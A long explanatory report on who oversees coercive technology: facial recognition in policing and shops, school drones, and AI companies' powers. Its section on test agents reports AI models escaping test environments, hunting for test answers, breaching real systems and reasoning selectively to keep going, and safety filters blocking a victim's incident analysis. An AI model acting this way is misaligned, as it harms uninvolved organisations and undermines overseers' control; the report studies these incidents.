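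The rule often fails at the next step, when police usually show the suspect's photograph to a witness. The software chose this person because he looks like the culprit, so a witness who picks him out has mostly confirmed the resemblance. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours. A security contractor had picked out his photograph, but had seen the theft only on video. In a 2024 settlement Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based on a match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

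The Washington Post found in January 2025 that at least eight Americans had been wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match. That is an undercount, because suspects often never learn that software identified them. The paper also examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. The sample included only departments that kept detailed records, and those that keep none are unlikely to be more careful. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that seven federal agencies had run about 60,000 searches without requiring training.

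Modern facial recognition software is very accurate under good conditions. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the best programs find the right person in a database of 12 million mugshots more than 99% of the time. But mugshots are well lit and face the camera. A blurred still from a shop's ceiling camera gives the software less detail to compare, and if the culprit isn't in the database, a program set to return candidates will still return someone. A 2019 NIST study of 189 programs found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones, although the best programs showed much smaller differences.

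Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software police use to search the national database and reported in December 2025 that, at one setting, searches returned a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9%. London's live system had a far lower false match rate. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and recorded ten false alerts, though eight involved Black people.

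Police control much of this error by setting the score a match must reach before an officer sees it. According to The Guardian, British police chiefs raised the threshold for the national database after learning of the bias. They reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that searches were producing fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

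### Live facial recognition in the European Union

The EU's AI Act treats live scanning of crowds as more dangerous than a search for one face after a crime, because live scanning checks everyone who walks past. Since February 2025 the Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack; and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

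Even when an exception applies, the country must first have passed a law allowing such use. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and get approval from a court or an independent authority, and they may look only for specific people. In an emergency they can start first, but must ask for approval within 24 hours and delete everything if it is refused. No decision that harms a person's legal position may rest on the software's output alone, which makes the principle behind the American "lead, not proof" policy a legal rule.

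The Act's requirements are looser for searches of recorded footage, so much depends on what counts as live. The Act counts scanning with a short delay as live, so that police can't escape the ban by waiting a few minutes. Hungary tested the boundary in March 2025 by allowing police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, a measure aimed mainly at Budapest Pride. Digital-rights groups argued that this broke the Act, because attending a banned march is nothing like the listed crimes. The ban also covers companies that scan crowds on behalf of the police. Shops that scan customers for their own purposes fall under data protection law instead.

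### What the fines against Clearview AI achieved

Clearview AI, whose facial recognition system Ukraine's defence ministry used, built its database by copying billions of photographs from websites and social media without asking anyone. Police upload a photograph of a face and receive matching pictures with links to where they appeared. In 2022 the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million. France fined it another €5.2 million when it did not comply, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The authorities also ordered it to delete the data of people living in their countries.

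Clearview has no office in Europe and argues that European law does not apply to it. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in October 2025, saying the company had ignored the fines against it. Britain's regulator spent years defending its £7.5 million fine in court, mostly over jurisdiction. The Dutch authority has considered holding Clearview's directors personally responsible, which might work better because directors travel and have their own assets.

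The fines against Clearview helped close the European market because they made clear to police that using its product was illegal. In 2021 Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police themselves, who could not ignore the penalty. The AI Act now also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping. But Europeans' photographs remain searchable from the United States, where an Illinois privacy law has had more effect than any European fine. In a 2022 settlement under that law, Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private businesses nationwide, but it kept its police customers.

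One of them was a sheriff's office in Louisiana, according to the New York Times. In 2022 its facial recognition match led to the arrest of Randal Reid, a Georgia man, for stealing handbags in Louisiana, where he said he had never been. He spent six days in jail. The detective's warrant application attributed the identification to a "credible source" and did not mention software, so the judge could not ask how reliable the software was.

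### What suppliers decide, and what a city can demand

Suppliers of facial recognition software often choose the photographs in the database and set the threshold for a match. The officer who acts on a match did not choose the photographs and may not know the threshold. Suppliers can also replace the underlying program in an update, after which the police can learn little about the new version from accuracy tests of the old one. Suppliers of police drones may also store the video.

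A city can regain some control through the purchase contract. It can set the match threshold for facial recognition, require notice and a new test before any update, keep ownership of its footage, ban the supplier from training products on that footage, and require a log of every search. For drones, it can refuse weapon attachments and cancel if the supplier offers them as an update. The Policing Project's *Accountability*, part of a model framework for police robots, argues that regulation should specify permitted uses rather than leave them to individual discretion. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) finds robots in first response and routine patrol as well as in the use of force, which suggests that the list of permitted uses must be broad. These contract terms are useful only if someone checks the logs, and a small department may have no one able to do so.

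A contract cannot control what the supplier does for other customers, or how it gathered its data beforehand. It also does not help when police get the technology without buying it. New Orleans restricted facial recognition by ordinance in 2022, allowing searches only in certain serious cases and through trained examiners. But from 2023, the city's officers received live alerts on their phones from Project NOLA, a private non-profit with more than 200 facial recognition cameras around the city. Project NOLA had no contract with the city, so the council had nothing to approve. The Washington Post linked the alerts to at least 34 arrests. The police chief paused them in April 2025, after the newspaper had begun asking questions.

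## Who checks a shop, school or stadium that uses AI on the people who enter?

A shop needs much less evidence to keep someone out than the police need to arrest them, because the owner can normally turn away anyone for almost any reason. Before facial recognition, guards could enforce a ban only against people they remembered, and a ban at one branch had little effect at the others. Facial recognition cameras at the door now let a chain enforce thousands of bans at once.

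### Where private force gets its legal basis

Guards and shop staff rely mainly on powers that any property owner or citizen has.

| Power | England and Wales | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | An occupier can withdraw permission to be on the premises, and staff may use reasonable force to remove someone who refuses to leave | Much the same, but refusing to leave is usually also a crime, so police can step in |
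| Detention | Anyone may arrest a person for theft or another fairly serious offence, if the arrest is necessary and no police officer can reasonably make it | Most states let a shop hold a suspected shoplifter for a reasonable time, on reasonable grounds |
| Defence | Anyone may use reasonable force to protect themselves or others | Broadly the same, though states differ on deadly force |

An owner can exclude a customer without proving that the customer stole anything, so a shopper ejected because of a false match may have no claim unless staff called him a thief in public or discriminated against him. Under British equality law, using software that wrongly flags Black shoppers more often than others could be indirect discrimination. In the United States, the main federal law against discrimination by businesses open to the public covers restaurants, cinemas and stadiums but not most shops.

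Accurate software can also enforce a petty ban. In 2022 the owner of Madison Square Garden in New York used facial recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing it. One lawyer had come with her daughter's Girl Scout troop to a Christmas show at another of the owner's venues.

Companies have good reason to tell staff to ask people to leave rather than detain them, because detention is riskier for the company. In England, a guard may arrest someone for a past theft only if a theft actually took place, and an honest mistake about that does not protect him. If the theft was real but the software identified the wrong person, a court would have to decide whether an alert on a phone gave the guard reasonable grounds for suspicion. Self-defence requires a present threat, so a watchlist entry about past violence may make a guard cautious but cannot justify hitting someone.

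### When constitutional limits apply

The US Supreme Court decided in 1921 that the Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private people. Britain's Human Rights Act likewise binds public authorities. Neither rule stops a supermarket from scanning every visitor without a warrant or any suspicion.

A public school is part of the state. In *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to searches by school staff, although it let them search on weaker grounds than police need. A company that works for the school may also be bound by the Constitution. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the Court held that a private doctor under contract to a state prison acted for the state when he treated prisoners. A pupil injured by a school's drone could similarly argue that the contractor flying it acted for the state.

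If American police ask a shop to look for a suspect, the shop may become their agent, and the Fourth Amendment then applies to its search. If the shop searches on its own initiative and hands over what it finds, police can normally use the result without a warrant. Many American guards are off-duty police officers, and courts tend to treat them as acting for the state when they show a badge or make an arrest.

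Stan (2026) reported in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* that Facewatch, a British company that runs a facial recognition watchlist for shops, plans to notify police about four seconds after a match. According to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a post on a pseudonymous blog, live testing of a related service, Facewatch Live, began on 23 October. The service sends case files with footage and witness statements to police forces, which Facewatch has not named.

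In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled against South Wales Police partly because its policy left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a facial recognition watchlist. Shop staff have at least as much discretion over whom to add to a shop's watchlist, so a police force that acts on their entries could be relying on a list that it could not lawfully have made in the same way.

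### Guard licences test the guard

Britain licenses guards under the Private Security Industry Act 2001, which created a regulator, the Security Industry Authority. Applicants must prove their identity, pass a criminal record check and complete training. Working without a required licence is a crime. Door staff need a licence, as do guards and camera operators who work for contractors. A guard whom a shop employs directly usually does not need one, and neither does a shop assistant who receives a facial recognition alert on her phone.

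The authority can withdraw the licence of a guard who assaults a customer, but it does not license software that keeps sending guards to the wrong customers. A 2025 law on terrorism, due to take effect in 2027 at the earliest, will give the authority a new role at large venues such as stadiums, which will have to take measures that can include monitoring the premises. The law may well lead venues to buy more surveillance software, but it sets no accuracy standard for that software.

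The United States has no federal licence for security guards. California requires guards to complete 40 hours of training, while Colorado has no statewide licence and leaves licensing to cities such as Denver. The rules were also written for guards who are in the building. It is unclear which state's rules, if any, cover a drone pilot in Texas who confronts someone in a Florida school.

The International Security Ligue, an association of large security companies, has published a statement on responsible AI and a deployment checklist. Drastic News' *International Security Ligue Issues Statement on Responsible Use of AI* describes the checklist as a concise guide for executives. The checklist is voluntary, like the toolkit for members of the international security code.

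### Rite Aid

The fullest official account of what can go wrong in shops comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. In December 2023 it settled a case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The case never went to trial, so the details below are the agency's allegations.

Staff uploaded pictures of people they suspected of crime, some from phones or blurred security footage, to a shared watchlist. Managers told them to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to tens of thousands of people. When the software found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones. According to the FTC, most entries carried an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. The software only assisted staff, but they had little reason to disagree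 with it because their training barely mentioned false matches and the company kept no proper record of how alerts turned out.

In one five-day period, one photograph produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 Rite Aid stores from New York to Seattle. Another, which staff uploaded in the Bronx, produced more than 1,000 alerts over several months, 99% of them around Los Angeles. A simple check on repeated alerts would have exposed the fault within days, because nobody can be in so many places. Rite Aid had not asked its first supplier whether anyone had tested the software, and the supplier's terms disclaimed responsibility for misidentification. False matches were more common in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas. Employees followed customers, searched them and accused them in front of their children.

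The FTC did not name a complainant. Reuters had exposed Rite Aid's cameras in July 2020, and the company told VentureBeat that it stopped using them before the agency began to investigate. Rite Aid was already under a 2010 FTC order on data security, which gave the agency a second ground for suing.

The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the photographs and any algorithms built from them. If it later used another automated biometric system, it would have to tell people when it added them to a database or acted against them, answer their complaints in writing, and shut the system down if it could not control the risks. The order gave the customers no money. Rite Aid went bankrupt a second time and closed its last stores in October 2025, while the ban was still in force.

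### Bunnings and Kmart

Australia's cases began in June 2022, when the consumer group CHOICE reported that the hardware chain Bunnings and the discount chain Kmart, which have the same owner, were scanning customers' faces. CHOICE asked the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) to investigate. Bunnings had used face-scanning software in more than 60 stores between 2018 and 2021 to look for people it considered dangerous or had caught stealing.

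The privacy commissioner ruled against Bunnings in November 2024. According to Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, the commissioner found that customers had not consented, signs were unclear or missing, staff lacked training, the company had no clear policy on the data, and scanning thousands of people went further than the problem required.

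Bunnings appealed, and on 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal set aside part of the ruling (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki 2026, *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*). The tribunal sided with Bunnings on the most important point, accepting that the scanning was lawful without consent because the law makes an exception for serious threats and unlawful activity, and Bunnings faced a serious problem with violence and theft. But it agreed with the commissioner that the company had not told customers properly. It also found that Bunnings should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment, as the OAIC reported. The commissioner did not appeal.

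The commissioner ruled against Kmart in September 2025. Kmart had scanned the faces of everyone who entered 28 stores between 2020 and 2022, mainly to catch people making fraudulent refund claims. The commissioner found that the scans did little to prevent fraud and that Kmart could have used less intrusive methods. Kmart said it was considering an appeal. The two cases suggest that a shop can more easily justify face scans to prevent violence against staff than to prevent refund fraud.

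The Bunnings decision made facial scanning more common. Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers’ faces across Australia* (2026) reported a planned national rollout, and Biometric Update's *Bunnings introducing facial recognition to 42 New Zealand stores* described a similar one. The OAIC rewrote its guidance for retailers to reflect the decision and still calls the legal test a "high bar". But chains now have a good idea of how to meet it, by putting up better signs and documenting their risk assessments.

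### Shared watchlists in Britain

Shops that use Facewatch share a watchlist, whereas Rite Aid used its own, so a report from one shop can lead another to refuse service. Facewatch's cameras scan everyone who enters and compare them with "subjects of interest" reported by shop staff. Big Brother Watch (2023), a privacy campaign group, objected that people can be listed without a conviction or even a police report against them. According to SmarterArticles, the group's 2022 complaint described alerts reaching shops within eight miles in London and up to 46 miles in very rural areas.

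Big Brother Watch made that complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, in July 2022. The complaint also named Southern Co-op, a supermarket chain. The ICO had already told Facewatch that February that its system breached eight provisions of data protection law, including those on fairness, lawful processing and criminal offence data. In March 2023 the ICO (2023) closed the case without a penalty because Facewatch had promised improvements, but warned that further incidents could reopen it. Bonner (2023), then a deputy commissioner, wrote that Facewatch would concentrate on repeat offenders and serious offences and keep vulnerable people off the list. The ICO later added that its decision was not a blanket approval.

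Byron Long's case is the kind of incident the warning was about. In April 2025, staff at a B&M discount shop in Cardiff told Long, 66, that he was barred for stealing goods worth £75. Shipton (2026), in *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused*, reports that he had paid £7 for cat treats on the visit in question and stolen nothing. The software appears to have recognised him correctly, but an employee had submitted a false report. Facewatch suspended that employee's access after the mistake was discovered. B&M apologised and offered a £25 voucher, which Long refused. He complained, and by February 2026 the ICO was seeking information from B&M and Facewatch.

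Police errors with facial recognition usually start with a lookalike, but a shop's list can wrongly include someone whom the software identifies correctly. Facewatch claims 99.98% accuracy, according to SmarterArticles, but that figure measures how well the software matches faces, not whether the people on the list did what they are accused of. Big Brother Watch's *The Guardian* (2026), a note on that newspaper's reporting, describes a former security guard who said that shops had put innocent people on the list for "malicious reasons". The group had heard from 21 people whom shops had wrongly flagged in the past year. That is few compared with the 516,739 alerts that Facewatch sent in 2025, according to the company's press release in Biometric Update's *Facewatch FRT records twice as many UK retail alerts in 2025*. But most people do not know whom to contact after a shop ejects them, and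 nobody has audited a sample of the entries on the list.

The ICO's *How data protection law can help protect businesses from crime* (2026) announced advice for small retailers that allows facial recognition but sets a "high bar" for its use. According to the law firm Wiggin, retailers have to show that it is necessary and that they considered less intrusive options. Large chains are meanwhile expanding their systems. SmarterArticles reports that Sainsbury's plans to extend Facewatch facial recognition from 55 stores to more than 200 by Christmas 2026. Tesco will use facial recognition on recorded footage across 3,000 stores, according to Big Brother Watch's *Daily Mail* (2026).

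### A supervised trial in New Zealand

New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, got involved before the technology spread, so he did not have to wait for a journalist or a victim to alert him. At his recommendation, the supermarket company Foodstuffs North Island ran a trial of it in 25 stores from February to September 2024, and he opened a formal inquiry while the trial was running.

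The trial also produced figures that British and American shops rarely publish. The cameras made 225,972,004 scans, counting repeat visits, and raised 1,742 alerts, or about one for every 130,000 scans. Staff confirmed 1,208 of the alerts. Nearly a third were therefore wrong or doubtful, though very few customers triggered a false alert. Staff approached the wrong person only nine times, according to RNZ (2025), so most of the 534 unconfirmed alerts evidently went no further. They asked two of the nine to leave. In one incident, staff in Rotorua ordered a Māori woman out even though she showed them identification, Consumer NZ reports. She took a discrimination claim to the Human Rights Review Tribunal.

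Webster concluded in June 2025 that the trial complied with the Privacy Act, largely because of its safeguards. Two trained employees had to check each match, stores did not share watchlists, and the system deleted almost all faces within a minute. He asked for further improvements before any permanent use. Foodstuffs North Island (2026) plans to continue under a new biometric privacy code.

Other chains have followed. Woolworths is testing facial recognition in two Auckland supermarkets because of a reported 360% rise in weapons incidents over four years, according to News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026). That percentage comes from the company and is hard to judge without the number of incidents. The Privacy Commissioner's *How retailers can protect personal information* (2026), published that September, promised detailed guidance on facial recognition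 in shops but had no date for it yet.

### Patrol robots and school drones

Privacy regulators say much less about machines that can physically touch people. Knightscope, a Californian company, rents out unarmed patrol robots that drive themselves around car parks and shopping centres and send video to human staff. In 2016 one knocked over a toddler at a Stanford shopping centre, causing minor injuries. The following year an animal shelter in San Francisco used a Knightscope robot to discourage homeless people from camping nearby. The city ended the patrols by threatening to fine the shelter for using the pavement without a permit. Most of the evidence that such robots reduce crime comes from accounts by the company and its customers.

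School drones are built to use force. In Central Florida Public Media's *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (2025), Mithril Defense's chief executive, Justin Marston, says its pilots first sound a siren and order the attacker to drop the gun and lie down, then use pepper spray if he refuses. The company argues that most of the shooting happens in the first two minutes, before police can arrive. This is a strong argument for having some defense already in the building, but it doesn't show that a drone can stop an attacker.

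Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, identifies some practical problems. The drones cannot fly through the closed doors that pupils shelter behind in a lockdown. They can break some windows, but not those coated in ballistic film. When several teachers press their alarms, pilots may not know where the attacker is. Curtis Lavarello, a school safety consultant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a pilot might hit a fleeing pupil or mistake a police officer for the gunman (*Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*, 2026).

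Marston also told the newspaper that the drones would not break up a schoolyard fight but could intervene if a pupil pulled a knife. This may be reasonable, since a knife can kill, but it is a wider use than the one legislators have mostly discussed, and a pilot would have to judge from a video feed whether the pupil was attacking anyone.

Legislators have acted mainly by paying for the drones. Florida and Georgia each approved roughly half a million dollars for pilot schemes, and in May 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives recommended opening some federal school safety grants to non-lethal drones. After the trials, schools would pay about 50 cents per square foot a year to lease the system, or around $100,000 for a high school of 200,000 square feet. Critics such as Jaclyn Corin, who survived the 2018 shooting in Parkland, Florida, ask what else schools could do with the money.

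Florida plans to count violent incidents, measure response times and survey people about whether they feel safer. These measures cannot show whether the drones stop gunmen, because school shootings are too rare. Education Week counted 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths in the first 20 weeks of 2026, in a country with about 100,000 public schools. At that rate, the nine schools now getting drones would together have one such shooting every few hundred years. The state would learn much more from realistic exercises with moving people, closed doors and false alarms. Florida approved another $564,000 for the second year before the drones at its first school had responded to any call.

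### Why privacy and consumer regulators got the job

Facial recognition in shops came mainly under privacy law because that law regulates the scan itself. The shop has duties to everyone who walks in, even people its staff never speak to, so a regulator can act without finding a victim. Spain's regulator did this in 2021 when it fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €2.5 million for scanning all its customers to find people whom courts had banned from its stores. The FTC has even broader power because it can sue most American businesses over unfair or deceptive practices.

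Consumer law also covers what sellers promise. In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, which makes AI weapons scanners for schools and stadiums, of exaggerating how well the scanners worked. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. The FTC could take similar action against a drone company that made unsupported claims about stopping gunmen.

Neither kind of law is well suited to judging the use of force. A pilot who rams the wrong pupil may have processed hardly any personal data, and the pupil's family would have to sue for negligence or assault. A privacy regulator can also do little when a stadium openly and accurately identifies someone it dislikes, unless the scanning itself was unlawful. Even when a regulator wins a case, the people guards humiliated may receive nothing.

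Enforcement is also slow. Rite Aid scanned customers for eight years before it stopped, and the FTC's order came three years later. Québec requires companies to notify its privacy regulator before they start using a biometric database. Biometric Update reported that the regulator could therefore block a planned trial by the grocery chain Metro before any customer was scanned. By contrast, Nicole Lawrence, a parent near Atlanta, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that she learned from the television news that Georgia had approached her child's high school about hosting drones.

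## Who oversees technology companies that hold coercive capabilities themselves?

The largest AI companies are harder to oversee than a shop that misuses facial recognition, because they build coercive capabilities and keep some of them in-house. Their models can break into computer systems, and the companies test the strongest ones before anyone outside has seen them. These companies and the big cloud providers can also cut off customers, including armies, that have come to depend on them. Some American politicians want to license private companies to attack foreign criminals' computers. New American laws on advanced AI deal mostly with the dangers of building and testing models. They hardly address the power to cut off customers or the proposed power to attack criminals' computers.

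### When test agents broke into real companies

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not name a culprit because it did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

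OpenAI (2026) said it had been measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, and had switched off some of the safeguards that normally stop them from trying. The agents escaped the test environment and searched for the test's answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They accessed five customer datasets, though Hugging Face found no effect on other models or applications that its customers use. They also accessed four accounts on other services.

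The software targeted Hugging Face without any human choosing it and without the knowledge of the people responsible for it. In Haiti, by contrast, a pilot watches the person he is about to kill, and in a shop an employee decides whether to approach a customer. How long OpenAI was unaware is disputed. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. California's Attorney General says in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI now claims to have realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Both accounts could be true if the team saw something odd and did not understand it. OpenAI's technical report in August acknowledged that the company had missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging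 Face breach* (2026).

Hugging Face also found that safeguards can hinder the victim of an attack. When its staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the work. Staff instead ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face less restricted access to its models.

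OpenAI's announcement led its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own tests. Anthropic started on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. It told the organisations on 27 July, although it could not reach one of them at first. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in the most serious case the model reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, harmful software that the model had published ran on 15 real computers. The earliest case dated from April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusions. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration by the company and its testing partner had left them connected.

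In August, while collecting records for an outside investigator, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but after a longer analysis it concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on. In a simulated version of one incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

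To its credit, Anthropic published these corrections itself, but they show why a company's first account of its own accident is a poor basis for regulation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has agreed with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and records. METR has urged companies to accept independent investigations as a general practice. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that METR suggests quicker, narrower reports to establish the basic facts.

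Government testing does not guarantee safety either. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, accusing it of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about its precautions. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. According to the complaint, the agents entered systems including foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. No court has ruled on these allegations.

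Part of the case concerns OpenAI's response to the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Other states have had similar concerns, and a coalition of 15 has demanded transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

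Criminal law fits these events badly. The main American computer crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, generally requires intent, and Hugging Face's chief executive has said he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious purpose. Bonta relies instead on the state's ban on unfair business practices and on public nuisance, an old doctrine against interfering with rights a whole community shares. California has used public nuisance against manufacturers of lead paint, but applying it to software tests is new.

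The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If each of the roughly 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be about $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if a court counted each misleading statement, or each customer who relied on one, as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and asks for court orders to end the practices. The orders probably matter most, since they could set conditions for future tests.

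### When a supplier cuts off an army

Companies can also affect the use of force by refusing to take part. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. Sources told the journalists that officers had used the recordings to help choose bombing targets in Gaza. As far as the reporting shows, AI software helped process the calls, and officers decided what to do about them.

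Microsoft said in May that it had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza. It later hired outside lawyers, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Its privacy commitments prevented it from looking at the customer's files, so it relied on business records such as the amount of storage used.

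Microsoft would probably not have known without the journalists. Its decision may have had little effect, because The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the first article. Microsoft continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense was about limits on the future use of its AI model, Claude. The department signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the company in July 2025 and later asked its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The talks collapsed in February 2026. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers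 that might let an adversary sabotage or spy on military systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

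The government's main argument is that voters elect the president and Congress writes the limits on surveillance and war, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's managers. It also argues that a commander cannot plan an operation around software whose maker might object halfway through. Anthropic answers that the law has not kept up with the technology, since agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant and AI can assemble them into a profile of almost anyone. It also considers current models too unreliable to select and attack targets on their own. On the risk of sabotage, it told the courts that it cannot switch off or alter Claude once the military runs it on classified networks.

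A cloud provider can stop a service in an afternoon, but a company that has handed over a finished model mostly influences it through training beforehand and updates later. If Anthropic is right that Claude is delivered the second way, the government's fear of a sudden withdrawal applies much better to Microsoft's product than to Claude. Updates would still be a concern, and the military could address some of it by testing each update before installing it.

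A supplier that refuses service can restrain the use of force, much as a reluctant guard can, but it may refuse for any reason. In 2022 Elon Musk declined Ukraine's request to activate his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied ever suspending services to the court. People who cheered the decision on Unit 8200 may well object to these cases, though all of them involve the same power to refuse service.

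Limits that a supplier states before a sale seem easier to defend than a sudden withdrawal afterward, because the customer can read them and buy elsewhere, and a legislature can override them. A government is free to refuse a supplier's terms, but designating the supplier a security risk goes much further, because other companies may then fear the same treatment if they ask for limits. But a supplier's refusal cannot replace a law on surveillance or autonomous weapons, because a competitor may accept the work.

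### Hacking on the government's behalf

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exception for victims who break into their attackers' computers, a practice known as hacking back. Tom Graves, then a Republican congressman from Georgia, proposed one in 2017 and again in 2019. His bill would have given victims who first notified the FBI a defence against prosecution for entering an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt the attack. Neither version became law. In 2021 Senators Steve Daines and Sheldon Whitehouse proposed only a study of the idea, but that proposal also failed to pass.

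A newer proposal would revive the letter of marque, a licence with which governments once allowed private ships to capture enemy vessels. The US Constitution lets Congress grant such letters, and Congress last did so in the War of 1812. Representative David Schweikert's Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act, introduced in August 2025, would let the president commission private parties to act abroad against people involved in cybercrime and seize their property. Licence holders would have to post a bond. The bill went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before its current term ends on 3 January 2027. President Trump's cyber strategy of March 2026 also promised companies incentives to disrupt adversaries' networks. But a strategy cannot create an exception to a criminal statute, so a company still needs legal authority, such as a court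 order, to disable a criminal's computers.

Supporters can point to a real problem. Americans told the FBI in 2024 that they had lost $16.6 billion to internet crime, and American police cannot raid a scam compound in Myanmar. Private security teams sometimes understand a criminal network better than the government does, and could act sooner.

The most common objection to letting companies strike back at attackers is that they would hit the wrong target. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, it had been investigating for days and still did not know that the attacker was an American company running a test. If it had struck back at the machines it could see, it might have damaged the accounts of uninvolved people, which the agents had also compromised. Such mistakes can happen even with a court order. In 2014 Microsoft persuaded a judge to give it control of internet addresses belonging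 to a small company, No-IP, so that it could disrupt criminals. It mistakenly cut off large numbers of legitimate users.

AI agents would make hacking back cheaper and faster, and could add errors of their own. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target. If a licensed company's agent made that mistake abroad, the company would have attacked an innocent business with its government's permission.

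Licensing private hackers also risks escalation. A foreign government may not care whether the intruder was a soldier or a contractor, and a licence from the president would make it easier to argue that the attack was legally an act of the United States. Limiting licences to criminal targets would reduce this risk only a little, because scam compounds often operate under the protection of local militias or officials. A private attack could also expose an American intelligence operation against the same network. If the United States licensed hackers, Russia or China could more easily defend doing the same.

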